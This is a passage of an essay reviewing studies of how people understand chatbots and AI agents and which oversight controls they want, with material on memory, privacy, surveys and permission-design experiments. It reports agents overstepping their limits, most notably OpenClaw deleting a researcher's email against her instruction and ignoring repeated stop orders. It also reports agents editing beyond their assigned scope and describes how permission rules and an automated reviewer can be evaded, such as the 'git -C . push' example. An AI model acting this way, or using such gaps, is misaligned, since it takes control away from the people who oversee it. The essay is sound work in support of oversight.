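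Twenty of the 21 participants had privacy concerns about Gemini, but only five had any about ChatGPT. Wang and colleagues think the Expedia logo in ChatGPT eased concerns by showing people that a familiar company was handling the search. If so, the logo, though accurate about Expedia, may have made it easier to overlook OpenAI. But the bookings also differed in other ways. ChatGPT sent people to Expedia's site to finish, whereas Gemini seemed to make the booking itself, and several participants already distrusted Google.

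The researchers then asked what participants would control if they had a "superpower" over their data. Most wanted a short notice before the chatbot collected booking details. One person wanted the system to delete the data automatically once the task was done, and another wanted to see which companies held it and delete it at any time. The last request is better than automatic deletion because a complete list of companies would include OpenAI, which would correct the Agent model and give the user somewhere to send a deletion request. Automatic deletion inside the chatbot would probably not delete Expedia's records.

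Six participants thought ChatGPT didn't need a privacy notice because it hadn't asked them for anything sensitive. They may have been right about that booking, but their mental model left out OpenAI, and a notice that named the company would have filled that gap.

Wang and colleagues found "no strong correlation" between people's mental models and the notices they preferred. This is one of the few direct checks on whether users' beliefs affect what they ask for, but it is a weak one. Three of the four groups had only four people each, so only a very large difference would have been visible, and there were no groups to compare for ChatGPT.

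### A worked example: what a chatbot remembers

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory*, interviewed 18 people in China, mostly students in their twenties, about ChatGPT's memory feature. Some thought memory lasted only one conversation. Others thought the company trained the model on their chats, and one feared that his data had been going into training "from the very beginning". A third group thought the system summarized conversations or picked out points to keep. Many admitted they didn't know, including an AI researcher who had never used the feature.

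Most of these ideas are partly right, because a chatbot can "remember" in more than one way. Within a conversation, the software sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so the model can refer back to them. One participant accurately described this as "the stacking of text content".

Stored memory works differently. During a conversation, the system picks out facts that may be useful later and saves them as short pieces of text linked to the user's account. In a later conversation, the software looks up saved entries that seem relevant to what the user writes and adds them to the model's input. This lookup is the "retrieval-augmented generation", or RAG, in the paper's title. The entries can be personal. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (2026), an analysis of memories that ChatGPT had stored, includes one about a user who "relies heavily on advice and recommendations from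 ChatGPT" because of money problems and limited access to doctors.

Zhang and colleagues report that people who thought memory lasted for only one conversation would open a new chat to "reset" a chatbot that kept following a bad instruction. Suppose a programmer once told ChatGPT to write code for an old version of a language and now wants the current version. If the old instruction is only in the conversation, a new chat removes it. If the system has also saved an entry such as "user works with the old version", it may add that entry to the new chat and write outdated code again. The programmer then needs to delete or correct the entry. But because a new chat often works, the programmer has little reason to suspect that anything carries over.

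People who expect a chatbot to remember too much usually learn of their mistake from its answer, while those who expect too little may never see the entry it saved. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) examined conversations in which people referred to earlier sessions that the model could not access. One user asked whether the chatbot remembered their last conversation, learned that it didn't, and went on to a new task.

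Zhang and colleagues warn that users who think a chatbot will forget what they tell it will reveal sensitive things. That is plausible, but the interviews hardly support it. Of the two people they quote as holding this belief, one said he filtered out significant personal data before typing, and the other worried about leaks of unpublished work.

*Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Mind* (2026) reports that explicitly asking ChatGPT to forget something does not remove it, although users can delete saved entries and whole conversations. The request is only another message to the model, much like typing "never delete my files" to an agent. Even deletion can leave a fact recoverable. In one of the paper's examples, a model could still infer a user's location from later messages after the researchers had removed the ones that stated it.

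Participants in the memory interviews wanted many controls, which would do different amounts of good.

| What participants wanted | How it would help | What it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| To approve or edit each entry before the system saves it | It would keep errors and unwanted facts out of stored memory | The conversation the entry came from |
| To delete entries, or have them expire | The software could no longer look them up | Facts that the system can infer from other text, and any copies the company keeps |
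| To switch memory off for one chat, or keep separate memories for separate purposes | It would stop old entries from affecting unrelated work | Possibly a new record, unless the system also stops saving |
| To see which entries the system used for an answer | Users could trace an odd answer to a saved entry and correct it | Uncertainty about how much the entry affected the answer |

Some of these controls already existed. One participant wished for something like a browser's incognito window, and Zhang and colleagues mention that OpenAI offered such a mode. Another had turned memory on but never opened the page for managing it. Making existing controls easier to find might help these users more than adding new ones.

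People may also misread a control once they find it. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) tested reactions to several chatbot privacy settings, including local-only processing, which keeps data on the user's own device. Some participants thought this setting was meant to make the chatbot faster. Someone who wanted privacy but understood the setting this way would have no reason to turn it on, even though it would have addressed a common privacy concern.

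The requests in the memory interviews do not always follow from the participants' theories. One participant said that memory did not carry over between conversations, but wanted the system to tell him which memory it had replaced. Another said that memory lasted only within one chat window, but complained that his old questions about combustion had turned up in unrelated coursework. They may have held several partial theories at once, as other users do about feeds. The procedure probably contributed too, because the interviewers asked what an ideal system would do when it creates, manages, uses and updates memories. A person can answer all four questions without believing that the present system has lasting memory.

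### What a screen-operating agent can see

Some agents operate websites on a user's behalf by clicking and typing as a person would. For *PrivWeb*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) asked 15 people in China, 14 of them men, what data such agents collect. The study has the same lead author as the memory interviews. Although all the participants were familiar with at least one such agent and 11 had a master's degree or a doctorate, many had no clear idea what data the agents collected or shared. They worried mostly about screenshots, which they thought the company might keep, reuse or pass on.

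These agents often work from screenshots, but many also read the page's underlying code, which can contain information the browser doesn't display, such as a home address in a closed menu. A user who watches the screen can therefore underestimate what the agent has read.

Zhang and colleagues are too sweeping when they describe some participants as mistaken for thinking that agents could collect company files from their laptops or expose payment details. An agent confined to a browser may have no access to files, but others run on the user's computer and can open them. The researchers themselves list financial details among the things an agent could leak. Whether a belief about "agents" is wrong depends on which agent the person has in mind and what permissions it has, which researchers can't determine from an interview about agents in general.

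One participant wanted to see each screenshot and whether the system had blurred anything in it, "to ensure the peace of mind". Blurring the screenshot would do little if the agent also received the page's code. Another participant wanted an alert and an extra confirmation whenever the agent reached sensitive material, which would help if the software blocked both the screenshot and the code until the user answered. But participants also disliked interruptions, and one said he would never read the documentation.

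They had improvised protections, some better than others. One replaced the names of people and organizations with codes before giving a document to an agent and restored them afterward, which keeps the names from the agent. Another used private browsing and a separate network connection. Private browsing can keep old history and logins out of reach, but the agent still sees every page it opens.

PrivWeb, the tool the researchers built in response, comes closer to what participants needed. It uses a small language model on the user's own computer to find personal information in a page and remove it before the agent receives the code or a screenshot. For the most sensitive kinds, such as financial details, it pauses the agent until the user chooses "Allow" or "Deny". In a test on 107 recorded sessions, its average accuracy was 75.4%, and its accuracy for online identities, such as account names,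 was 71.1%. In a separate study, 14 people said they felt their privacy was at less risk with PrivWeb, and they were probably right. PrivWeb also shows users every page element the agent interacts with. If users notice personal information that the tool missed, they can click it to hide it from the agent from then on.

### Watching people use agents

Interviews collect the beliefs that people can put into words. A usability test can also show a mistaken belief leading someone to do the wrong thing. For *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2026) had 31 people try two commercial agents, OpenAI's Operator and Manus. Each person spent 20 minutes on each of two tasks, such as planning a holiday or making slides for a talk, while thinking aloud. Most used chatbots often, but none had used an agent before.

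Operator made slides in Google Slides, so it needed the user to sign in. It asked them to press "Take Over", which let them control the agent's browser briefly and then hand it back. At least one person thought Operator was asking her to make the slides herself and complained that "you're throwing the job back at me", though the agent was trying to do the work. She also wanted to see an outline and designs before it asked her for anything. A button labeled "Sign in, then hand back" might have cleared up the misunderstanding, and a draft outline would have shown her that work had begun.

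Fourteen of the 31 participants ran into at least one operational error, such as a website that blocked the agent as a suspected bot. Operator usually froze without an error message. Many people didn't notice the problem ("I didn't realize it was failing," one said), and others blamed the website, their computer's security settings or themselves. These users could not have overseen the agent well, even if they were willing to step in.

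One participant asked for "a pause button if it's going off the rails", and another wanted a stop button. Both requests make sense if the software actually halts the agent's tools. But a pause button helps only someone who can tell that the agent has gone wrong, and it cannot recall an email already sent. Shome and colleagues recommend letting users review the plan beforehand and undo actions afterward, and having the agent detect when it is stuck. Manus already accepted new instructions while it was working, but several people missed the message about this or feared that a new instruction would disrupt the agent's work.

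Participants also had trouble when agents used unfamiliar tools. Manus surprised one participant by making slides in HTML, the code used for web pages. When Operator did something similar, another participant felt left out and became pessimistic about the result. The agents' choice is understandable, since a language model can generate code directly, while arranging boxes in a slide editor takes many separate steps. But a user who could have spotted a bad slide halfway through may see only code. Participants wanted to edit the slides themselves, which would let them check and fix what they could see. Editing would not show them where the agent had found its facts, though, and in another task one participant caught Manus recommending courses that did not exist.

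Participants disagreed about how much the agent should report. Some wanted only the finished work, and one called the text "almost an overwhelming amount of information". Others wanted regular updates to follow its progress. Both groups had trouble finding the important steps in the log. One participant wondered whether hiding the log would make Manus faster. Hiding text the agent still generates would save almost no time, though having it generate fewer reports might save some. Either way, a user who acted on this theory would lose one of the few ways to see what the agent was doing.

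Participants still liked the agents. Average usability scores ranged from about 70 to 91 out of 100, depending on the agent and the task, and some participants stayed positive even when the agent had failed. A developer who relied on satisfaction ratings could miss that users were unable to supervise the product. Shome and colleagues chose simple tasks and tested early versions of two products, so the particular errors may already be out of date. Newer agents probably freeze less often, but their users will also have fewer chances to discover their own misunderstandings.

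Experience with software may not solve the problem. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners were also more confident about what they could observe than about how an agent decides when to ask permission.

### Early adopters' pictures of several agents

In some systems, several agents divide up a task and exchange messages. Naik, Toombs and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Collaboration Using Mental Models of Early Adopters*, interviewed 13 Microsoft employees who had built or experimented with such systems. Eight had technical jobs, and the rest had roles such as product manager or designer. Some participants compared the agents to a team of experts. One compared them to the trades on a construction site, the front and back offices of a business, and a personal shopper who consults different shops. Others compared them to ordinary software components that each do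 one small job.

Comparing agents to a team shows how the work is divided but can mislead people about how independent the agents are. Human experts have different training, so a second expert may catch what the first missed. A "writer" agent and a "reviewer" agent may be the same language model with different instructions, and so may well make the same mistakes. Someone who thinks of them as two experts might ask for another reviewer when they need a different kind of check, such as a test that runs the code or a person who reads the source.

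The participants described times when one agent's error had fed into another's work, and when agents had got stuck in loops until somebody noticed. To find such errors, one participant wanted to see the agents' exchanges laid out like a group chat or as a diagram of how information flowed. Another wanted a record of what information the agents had retrieved and the reasons for their decisions.

A record of messages and retrieved information would help, because agents affect one another largely through the text and files they pass along. An engineer could use it to find where a wrong figure first appeared. The reasons agents give for their decisions are less certain to help, since they would also be text generated by a model. Naik and colleagues also see a need for checkpoints where a person steps in, which would interrupt a loop and limit how far an error could spread.

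These requests are the best informed in the interview studies, and they seem to come more from having to debug the systems than from any of the comparisons users made. Naik and colleagues say that mental models guide how users manage risks, but they did not check whether people who described agents as teams asked for different things than people who described them as software components. They could hardly have done so with 13 people from one company, many of whom had used only prototypes or internal tools.

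### When requests change and the agent stays the same

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) gives some reason to doubt that a user's theory of an agent determines which controls they want, although the study did not measure theories. If it did determine them, users should want much the same controls whatever the task. Twenty computer science undergraduates used OpenClaw, an agent that runs on a person's own computer, for five tasks in one session of about 45 minutes. They looked for a tuition deadline, emailed a professor, compared internship offers, planned a schedule and checked that an assignment was ready to submit. After each task they rated the agent from 1 to 5.

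The students trusted the agent least with the email task, with an average of 3.10, and most wanted it to ask before acting there, at 4.65. For tasks such as finding a file or planning a schedule, they were happy to let the agent work without asking. Their theories of OpenClaw probably changed little in less than an hour, so the differences more likely reflect the harm each action could do them. Pochampally and colleagues attribute the result to a sent email being irreversible and visible to other people. That may be right, but only one of the five tasks involved such an action, so other features of that task could also explain the result.

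Students also regretted letting the agent act without showing them a preview, even when they rated the result a success. Pochampally and colleagues describe this as the agent going beyond what the user would have authorized. But the students' assigned task was to have the agent draft and send the email, so this was not overreach in the usual sense. They seem to have wanted to check the email before it was sent. A runtime approval could let them do that if the software held the email and showed the recipient, the full text and any attachments. If it asked only whether the agent could use email, they would be approving a message they had not read.

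## Surveys and online discussions of what people believe and want

Interviews with 13 or 21 people can show how a theory fits together, but not how common it is. In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a US think tank, and Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what a chatbot is doing when it answers a question. The institute's analysis focused on attitudes toward AI, but the institute also released the full dataset. *How do people think AI works* (2026), a post on Punya Mishra's blog, reports the answers about how chatbots work.

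Forty-five percent said a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, and 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses. Another 6% thought a person in the background writes each answer. Only 28% chose the option scored as correct, that it uses patterns it has learned to guess which words should come next. Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing the correct option and 44% choosing the database.

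Some of the 45% may have been less wrong than the scoring implies. By 2025 several chatbots could search the web before answering, so anyone who had seen one do this had a reason to pick the option about looking things up. The words "exact answer" are still wrong, because the model composes its reply from the search results. "Guessing" is also an unflattering word for something people rely on. With only four options, the survey can't distinguish people who firmly believe the database theory from people who picked the answer that seemed least strange.

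Respondents did a little better on how chatbots learn to write. Thirty-nine percent said the AI had read huge amounts of text, 33% that programmers had written rules, and 23% that people had typed in answers to millions of questions. So at least 11% of respondents knew the system learned from text but did not think it answers by predicting words.

The blog post plausibly argues that people who think a chatbot looks up verified facts will trust it too much, but many people seem to expect errors however they think it works. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Of these, 65.6% agreed that AI may give a wrong answer when asked for a fact, and 53.3% had seen a wrong answer that sounded real. If the two samples are comparable, at least a tenth of adults think a chatbot looks up answers in a database and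 still expect factual mistakes, perhaps because they think the database contains errors.

The post also concludes that half the public doesn't know that AI can make things up, because only 51% of Searchlight's respondents understood what AI "hallucinations" are. Another 21% thought the term meant that the AI creates images in its mind, and 18% thought it meant that too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. But the question may have mostly tested whether people knew the term. In the survey by Eom and colleagues, only 39.7% said they knew what people mean by AI hallucinating, far fewer than knew about the errors themselves.

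### What each belief would make seem sensible

The published Searchlight figures do not show which safeguards people with each belief wanted, so the table below is inferred. It pairs each belief with a safeguard that someone who held it might reasonably request, and gives that safeguard's likely effect on an agent built around a language model.

| Belief about how it answers | Safeguard that would seem sensible | Likely effect |
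|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | Have experts approve the database, and let users report wrong entries | Fewer errors copied from bad sources, but the model could still misstate a good source or act on it wrongly |
| It follows a script | Have someone approve every response in advance | Unworkable for text, which the model composes afresh, but workable for actions, because software can limit the agent to an approved list |
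| A person writes each answer | Vet and supervise the staff | Almost none, because no staff are writing the answers |
| It predicts words | Check its answers against another source | Catches many false statements, but too late if the agent has already acted on them |

Suppose an agent books flights. Someone with the database theory would want it to use the airline's own timetable. That would help, but the agent could read the right timetable and still enter the 12th when the user said the 21st. A screen showing the date, route and price before payment would let the user catch the mistake, but someone with the database theory would have no particular reason to ask for one.

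The script theory is less accurate but might lead users to ask for better oversight. Someone who thinks that everything an agent does comes from a prepared list might ask to see the list and cross out the dangerous items. An agent's tools do form such a list, and the software can stop the agent from using any that are crossed out. Similarly, people who turn the thermostat down at night save fuel even if they are wrong about why.

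The correct answer can mislead people too. Someone who knows that a language model only predicts words may conclude that the worst it can produce is a false sentence. In an agent, some of those words can be commands that delete a file or send a payment. Searchlight asked about chatbots, so a respondent could answer correctly without knowing this.

In the Wisconsin survey by Eom and colleagues, 41.5% of respondents agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33.3% disagreed. The statement could mean that these systems have no aims of their own, or that they never go beyond their instructions. People who believe the second would see no need for protection against overreach and might focus entirely on wording their instructions carefully. They may also be thinking only of their own instructions, but agents sometimes follow instructions they find in web pages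 and emails written by strangers.

Fewer people believe that AI has intentions of its own. Verasight's *People are not convinced AI assistants have intentions*, a September 2025 poll of 353 people, found that 37% said their main AI assistant probably or definitely has intentions, while 47% said it does not. People who see intentions in an agent might judge it by whether it seems well-meaning and focus less on which tools it can use.

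### Demand for regulation

Most Americans want more regulation of AI, including many who are enthusiastic about it. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*, a survey of 1,330 US adults in February and March 2026, 65% said that the government had done too little to regulate AI. Among people who expected AI's impact on the country to be very negative, 83% said this, as did 43% of those who expected it to be very positive. When the center repeated the question in June and July for *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 68% said "too little", a rise that could be due to chance.

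Frequent AI users were slightly less keen on regulation. In the summer survey, 63% of those who had used AI many times or almost daily in the past month said there was "too little" regulation, compared with 71% of those who had not used it at all. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in October that 66% wanted more regulation and 12% wanted less. The public most trusted independent experts outside government and the industry to regulate AI.

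These polls show that people are concerned, but reveal little about which remedies they want. Someone who wants the government to inspect a chatbot's database and someone who wants a law against agents spending money without permission could both answer "more regulation," even if they had opposite theories of how AI works.

Among large studies, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, comes closest to linking beliefs about AI with demand for regulation in the same people. The study surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. Respondents rated their agreement that AI requires regulation on a scale from 1 to 7, and later answered three factual questions about AI. Those who got all three right scored about a quarter of a point higher on support for regulation, after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, perceived risk and several other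 factors.

This is some evidence against the idea that people want AI regulated because they know little about it. But none of the three quiz questions was about how AI works. In one, respondents had to pick the AI application from a list that included face recognition and an electric pencil sharpener. In another, they had to pick the company that develops AI from a list that included Anthropic and the shipping firm Maersk. The third was about a feared consequence of AI, and the right answer was deepfakes, so it partly tested whether people had heard of a reason to regulate. Careless respondents may also explain some of the difference, since someone clicking at random would fail the quiz and give middling answers about regulation.

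Lundgren and Tallberg also had people choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. People chose proposals to protect safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals to promote innovation, and the preference was stronger among those who thought AI's consequences for society were unpredictable. Yet those people were, if anything, very slightly less likely to agree that AI needs regulation (a correlation of −0.07). A belief about AI can therefore affect which rules people prefer without increasing their support for regulation.

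Other surveys partly address this question. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems (2025)* covers both beliefs and governance preferences, but the beliefs are about whether AI could have experiences and what such systems would be like. Eom and colleagues asked whether generative AI does only what humans tell it and whether it should be held responsible for the consequences of its decisions. They found that 65.3% thought it should be held responsible, but did not report how individuals' answers to the two questions were related.

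No published survey appears to have asked people both how they think AI works and what oversight they want, and then reported whether the answers are correlated. Searchlight's public dataset might allow a first test of this, if its questions on attitudes cover oversight in enough detail. Even a clear correlation would not show that people's beliefs about AI caused them to want a particular kind of oversight.

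### What "human control" means to different people

Eight in ten US adults think the government should make it a priority to keep AI under human control, according to AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), but they may not all want the same thing. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) argue that "human control" meant different things in two new communities on the discussion site Reddit. Members of r/openclaw discussed running OpenClaw, the agent that the computer science students used for emails and schedules. Members of r/moltbook discussed Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and people mostly watch.

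Shi and DiFranzo interpret control in r/openclaw as limits on action: what an agent may run, with which permissions, and how to undo the result. They think control in r/moltbook meant legitimacy, because people wanted to know how to interpret an agent's posts, who was responsible for them, and whether agents deserved to be treated as social actors.

The distinction is sensible, but the study's method gives it little support. Both communities became active on January 30, 2026, and the data stop on February 6, so the 698 threads cover about a week. The researchers used topic modeling, in which software finds groups of words that tend to appear together and estimates how much of each thread belongs to each group. They settled on three groups, or topics. The software does not name topics, so one analyst matched each to one of six oversight themes.

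Under this scheme, "Human Control/Oversight" made up 54.57% of the discussion in r/openclaw and 20.11% in r/moltbook. The largest theme in r/moltbook, at 79.02%, was "Reliability/Execution Risk", which the researchers define as failure, instability and unexpected behavior. That fits poorly with the community's supposed preoccupation with legitimacy. The scheme's "Uncanny/Trust and Social Risk" theme would have fitted well, but the analyst did not assign it to any of the three topics used for the comparison.

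Shi and DiFranzo don't say which label they gave each topic, but they list each topic's most typical words. Only one list includes "moltbook", so that topic presumably accounts for most of the r/moltbook threads. Its other top words are "agent", "human", "post", "like", "bot", "think", "one", "people" and "system", none of which suggests that something failed to run. Another analyst might have labeled the topic "trust", or just "talk about Moltbook", and the 79% would then have supported a different conclusion. "Control" and "permission" aren't among the top words for any of the three topics.

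The statistical tests show that the two communities talked about different things, and a second method of grouping the threads gave a similar result. But people installing software and people discussing a social network would differ on almost any measure, so the tests don't show that the two communities meant different things by "human control". To show that, someone would have to read the posts that use the phrase, as researchers did with tweets from the Twitter timeline protest.

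Pollsters could test the idea more directly by asking people who want AI under human control whether they would be satisfied with a stop button, a rule that a person makes the final decision, or a label on everything an AI writes. A stop button would not help someone who worries that people take an agent's posts too seriously.

### What software practitioners say they understand and want

People who work with agents every day can be more specific. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, then surveyed 115 others to see whether they recognized the same patterns. The researchers put the questions on permissions to 107 of the 115, leaving out those who had never noticed an agent asking for permission.

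Seventy-three percent of the survey respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, 24.3% claimed partial understanding, and 0.9% said they had none. Yet 62.6% had doubted whether agents were doing what they said they were doing. At least a third of the sample therefore both claimed full understanding and had such doubts.

These seemingly contradictory answers can be consistent. An agent's statement that it has run the tests is generated text, and a person who understands this has good reason to check. One respondent reported understanding the technical setup but sometimes doubting the agent's claims and stepping in. The 73% is harder to accept at face value, because nobody tested it. Almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain themselves aloud, described their understanding as partial or absent. One of them said he understood only the output and "observable things".

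Of the respondents, 73.9% reviewed an agent's changes by hand, 67.0% read its reasoning trace or logs, and 39.1% used another tool or agent to check its work. But 42.1% sometimes skipped the reasoning or stopped reading it early because they were tired, short of time or had too much text to read. For someone who doubts an agent's account, a reasoning trace is less useful than the changed files or a log kept by the surrounding software, because the trace comes from the same model. The files show what the agent left behind, and the log shows which commands ran.

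Respondents read permission requests less thoroughly than they read finished work. Fewer than half (47.7%) said they read the requests carefully, although 70.1% said elsewhere in the survey that they paid close attention to permissions. A third skimmed, 31.8% looked for the file name, 25.2% looked at the command or title, and 20.6% approved by default. People could choose more than one answer, and some probably do all of these on different days. One interviewee who read every request called it exhausting. Another complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the purpose of working faster.

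Of the respondents, 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write, to delete or to gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they had not expected. A third said they had become less careful over time. Because these are self-reports, the true figures for careful reading are probably lower, and experiments that record what people approve are a better guide.

Most respondents also had firm limits. Nearly all (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access. But 61.7% would never let it see sensitive data, 58.9% ruled out email and other personal information, and 56.1% would never give it full administrative control of the machine. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether, perhaps because programmers often keep copies that let them recover a deleted file, while an email or password that an agent has passed on is harder to take back.

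When the researchers asked what they would change, respondents chose these features from a list based on the interviews:

| What respondents wanted | Share |
|---|---|
| A lasting record or audit log of what the agent did | 57.9% |
| Finer control over permissions or resources | 56.1% |
| More transparency about the agent's activity | 47.7% |
| A clearer view of what the agent had accessed | 45.8% |

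An audit log would answer the doubts that 62.6% reported, if the software writes it and the agent can't edit it. But the log wouldn't stop the agent from doing anything, and people who already skip the reasoning trace may skip the log too. Salerno and colleagues recommend making the important actions easier to find instead of just showing more.

Finer permissions can prevent harm without anyone having to watch the agent. One respondent wanted to confine an agent to chosen folders and tools so that it would not need constant attention. In the interviews, one practitioner gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. A standing rule limiting the agent to that project's folder would have prevented this. Such a rule would not have helped another interviewee, whose agent created extra files and rewrote a README (the file that introduces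 a project) in places where it had permission to work.

A third interviewee denied several of the agent's requests while debugging. The agent then stopped asking and tried another method, and he could not tell whether it was consistent with his refusals. Each "deny" had blocked one action, but he seems to have meant to rule out the whole approach. None of the four features on the list would let him do that, although a detailed log would have shown him what the agent did next.

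These practitioners are not typical users. They volunteered through professional contacts, Reddit, LinkedIn and similar channels, which probably attracted people with strong views on permissions. The researchers did not report whether those who claimed full understanding wanted different controls from the rest. They asked the same people about both, so they could make this comparison, but it would only measure how well people think they understand agents.

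### Was Anthropic secretly degrading Claude?

Outsiders usually can't check users' theories about commercial AI, but in one case the company published a detailed account of what had happened. In August 2025, many users of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, complained online that its answers had got worse. A popular theory was that Anthropic was deliberately degrading Claude to save money, by secretly substituting a cheaper version or cutting quality at busy times.

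In a post-mortem that September, Anthropic confirmed that many answers had been worse but said it never lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. It traced the problem to three overlapping bugs. The first sent some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. It affected under 1% of requests to one model, Claude Sonnet 4, in early August, but 16% in the worst hour at the end of the month. The second occasionally made the model pick very unlikely words, so the reply to a question in English might include a few Thai or Chinese characters. The third, a fault in a compiler (a program that prepares code to run on particular chips), interfered with the choice of the next word.

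If the company's account is right, the users had noticed a real problem but explained it wrongly. Anthropic had an obvious interest in denying their theory, and outsiders could not inspect its servers. Still, the bugs explain details that cost-cutting does not, such as Thai characters in an English answer. The first bug also tended to keep sending the same person to the wrong servers, so some people got one bad answer after another while others saw nothing unusual. To those affected, this could easily have looked deliberate.

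Some users demanded that Anthropic admit to the downgrade, and some wanted refunds. Refunds would have compensated them without fixing the problem. Users who believed the theory would naturally ask for a promise never to substitute a cheaper model, but that would not have helped either. By Anthropic's account, it had made no such substitution, and bugs were spoiling answers throughout August.

Better testing would have helped more. Anthropic said its usual evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, and that it would run more sensitive tests continuously on its public systems. Users could have run a small test of their own by saving a few tasks Claude had handled well and repeating them each week, although they could easily have missed a bug that affects a few requests in a hundred. They could also report bad answers through the product.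 Anthropic's privacy rules limited its engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, so the company could learn from a Reddit complaint that something was wrong, but its engineers got no example to examine.

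## Experiments on the permission controls that users ask for

Many users want an agent to check with them before it acts. The students who tried OpenClaw wanted this most when it was about to send an email. Telling the agent itself to check first may not work, as a safety researcher discovered in February 2026.

### The inbox incident

Summer Yue, who directs alignment and safety research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave OpenClaw access to her email. She told it to suggest what it would archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to", according to her posts, which Willison (2026) reproduced. The agent started deleting mail anyway. Her screenshot shows her asking at 6:00 p.m. what it was doing, then ordering it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03 while it kept running commands. One command, labeled a "nuclear option", would trash everything older than February 15 except messages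 on a keep list. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone and had to run to the computer hosting it.

Yue had already tried the agent on a small test inbox, where it worked as she wanted. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session gets too long, the software replaces the older part with a shorter summary. Yue said that this was how her original instruction got lost. Compaction doesn't explain why the agent also ignored her orders to stop, because those were new.

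Yue called this a "rookie mistake", according to Ahmed (2026) in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*. The published accounts, including the technical explanation, are based on her own posts. Trying an agent on a copy first is still good practice, but the copy has to share whatever feature of the original causes the failure, and few users would guess that inbox size matters.

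### Why an instruction is not a rule

Yue's instruction was a sentence in the model's input, like "never delete my files" typed into a chat, whereas the software could have enforced a standing rule.

According to Anthropic's documentation for its coding agent, Claude Code, the software checks each request against deny rules, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. If an ask rule of this kind had covered the agent's email commands, the software would have held each deletion until Yue answered. Compaction would have made no difference, because the rule is in a settings file and not in the conversation.

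People can misjudge rules too. Someone who denies every command for Amazon's cloud service but allows the one that lists stored files may expect the exception to work. It won't, because the deny rule overrides the allow rule, but this mistake is only inconvenient. Expecting a deny rule to cover more than it does is more dangerous. A rule against commands that begin with "git push", which upload a programmer's changes, does not match "git -C . push", which does the same thing. Anthropic warns that a rule like this is not a security boundary around the program.

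### Three ways to decide whether an action runs

Runtime approval leaves each decision to the user, so it protects people only if they read the agent's request and can tell from it what the action will do.

With automated review, a second model makes some or all of these decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one such system. Read-only tools and edits inside the project folder need no review, and the reviewing model checks most other actions. It receives the user's messages and the requested action but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve. A quick first pass flags suspicious actions, and a slower pass reasons about those actions. When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software prompts the user.

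Anthropic tested this system on 52 real cases in which an agent had overreached, and the reviewer missed 17% of them. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that the company examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but was wrong about what the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to a force-push, which overwrites the project's recorded history.

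Users set standing rules before the agent starts. With a rule of "allow" or "never", the user decides in advance whether the agent may take an action, but with a rule of "ask", the agent must get the user's approval at runtime.

### Yan's comparison of the three designs

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports that standing rules gave the weakest protection, even though they sound like the strongest of these controls because users write them calmly and the software enforces them.

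Yan recruited US residents online in August 2026, excluded people who work in the software industry, and analyzed results from 113 participants. Each participant supervised a simulated agent through a day of errands, from morning email to a trip to the airport and tidying up in the evening. The agent proposed 18 actions, described in plain language. The day's stated goals required 11 of these, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

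One group approved or denied every action. For another group, a model had reviewed the actions beforehand, allowing eight to run and referring the other ten, including all seven overreach actions, to the participant. Before the day began, participants in the last group set a standing rule of "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. Five routine actions, such as looking up the travel time, fit none of these categories and ran automatically.

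| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runtime approval | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142 seconds |
| Automated review | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120 seconds |
| Standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 seconds, including setup |

After statistical adjustment, the standing-rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the runtime-approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the automated-review group, but this difference was no longer reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. In all three groups, the agent completed most of the required actions. Standing rules reduced the number of prompts, but Yan found no reliable reduction in total time compared with runtime approval.

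### What people did with their rules

The 35 people in the standing-rules group wrote 140 rules between them. They chose "ask" for 114, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10, so they put off most of the decisions they could have made in advance.

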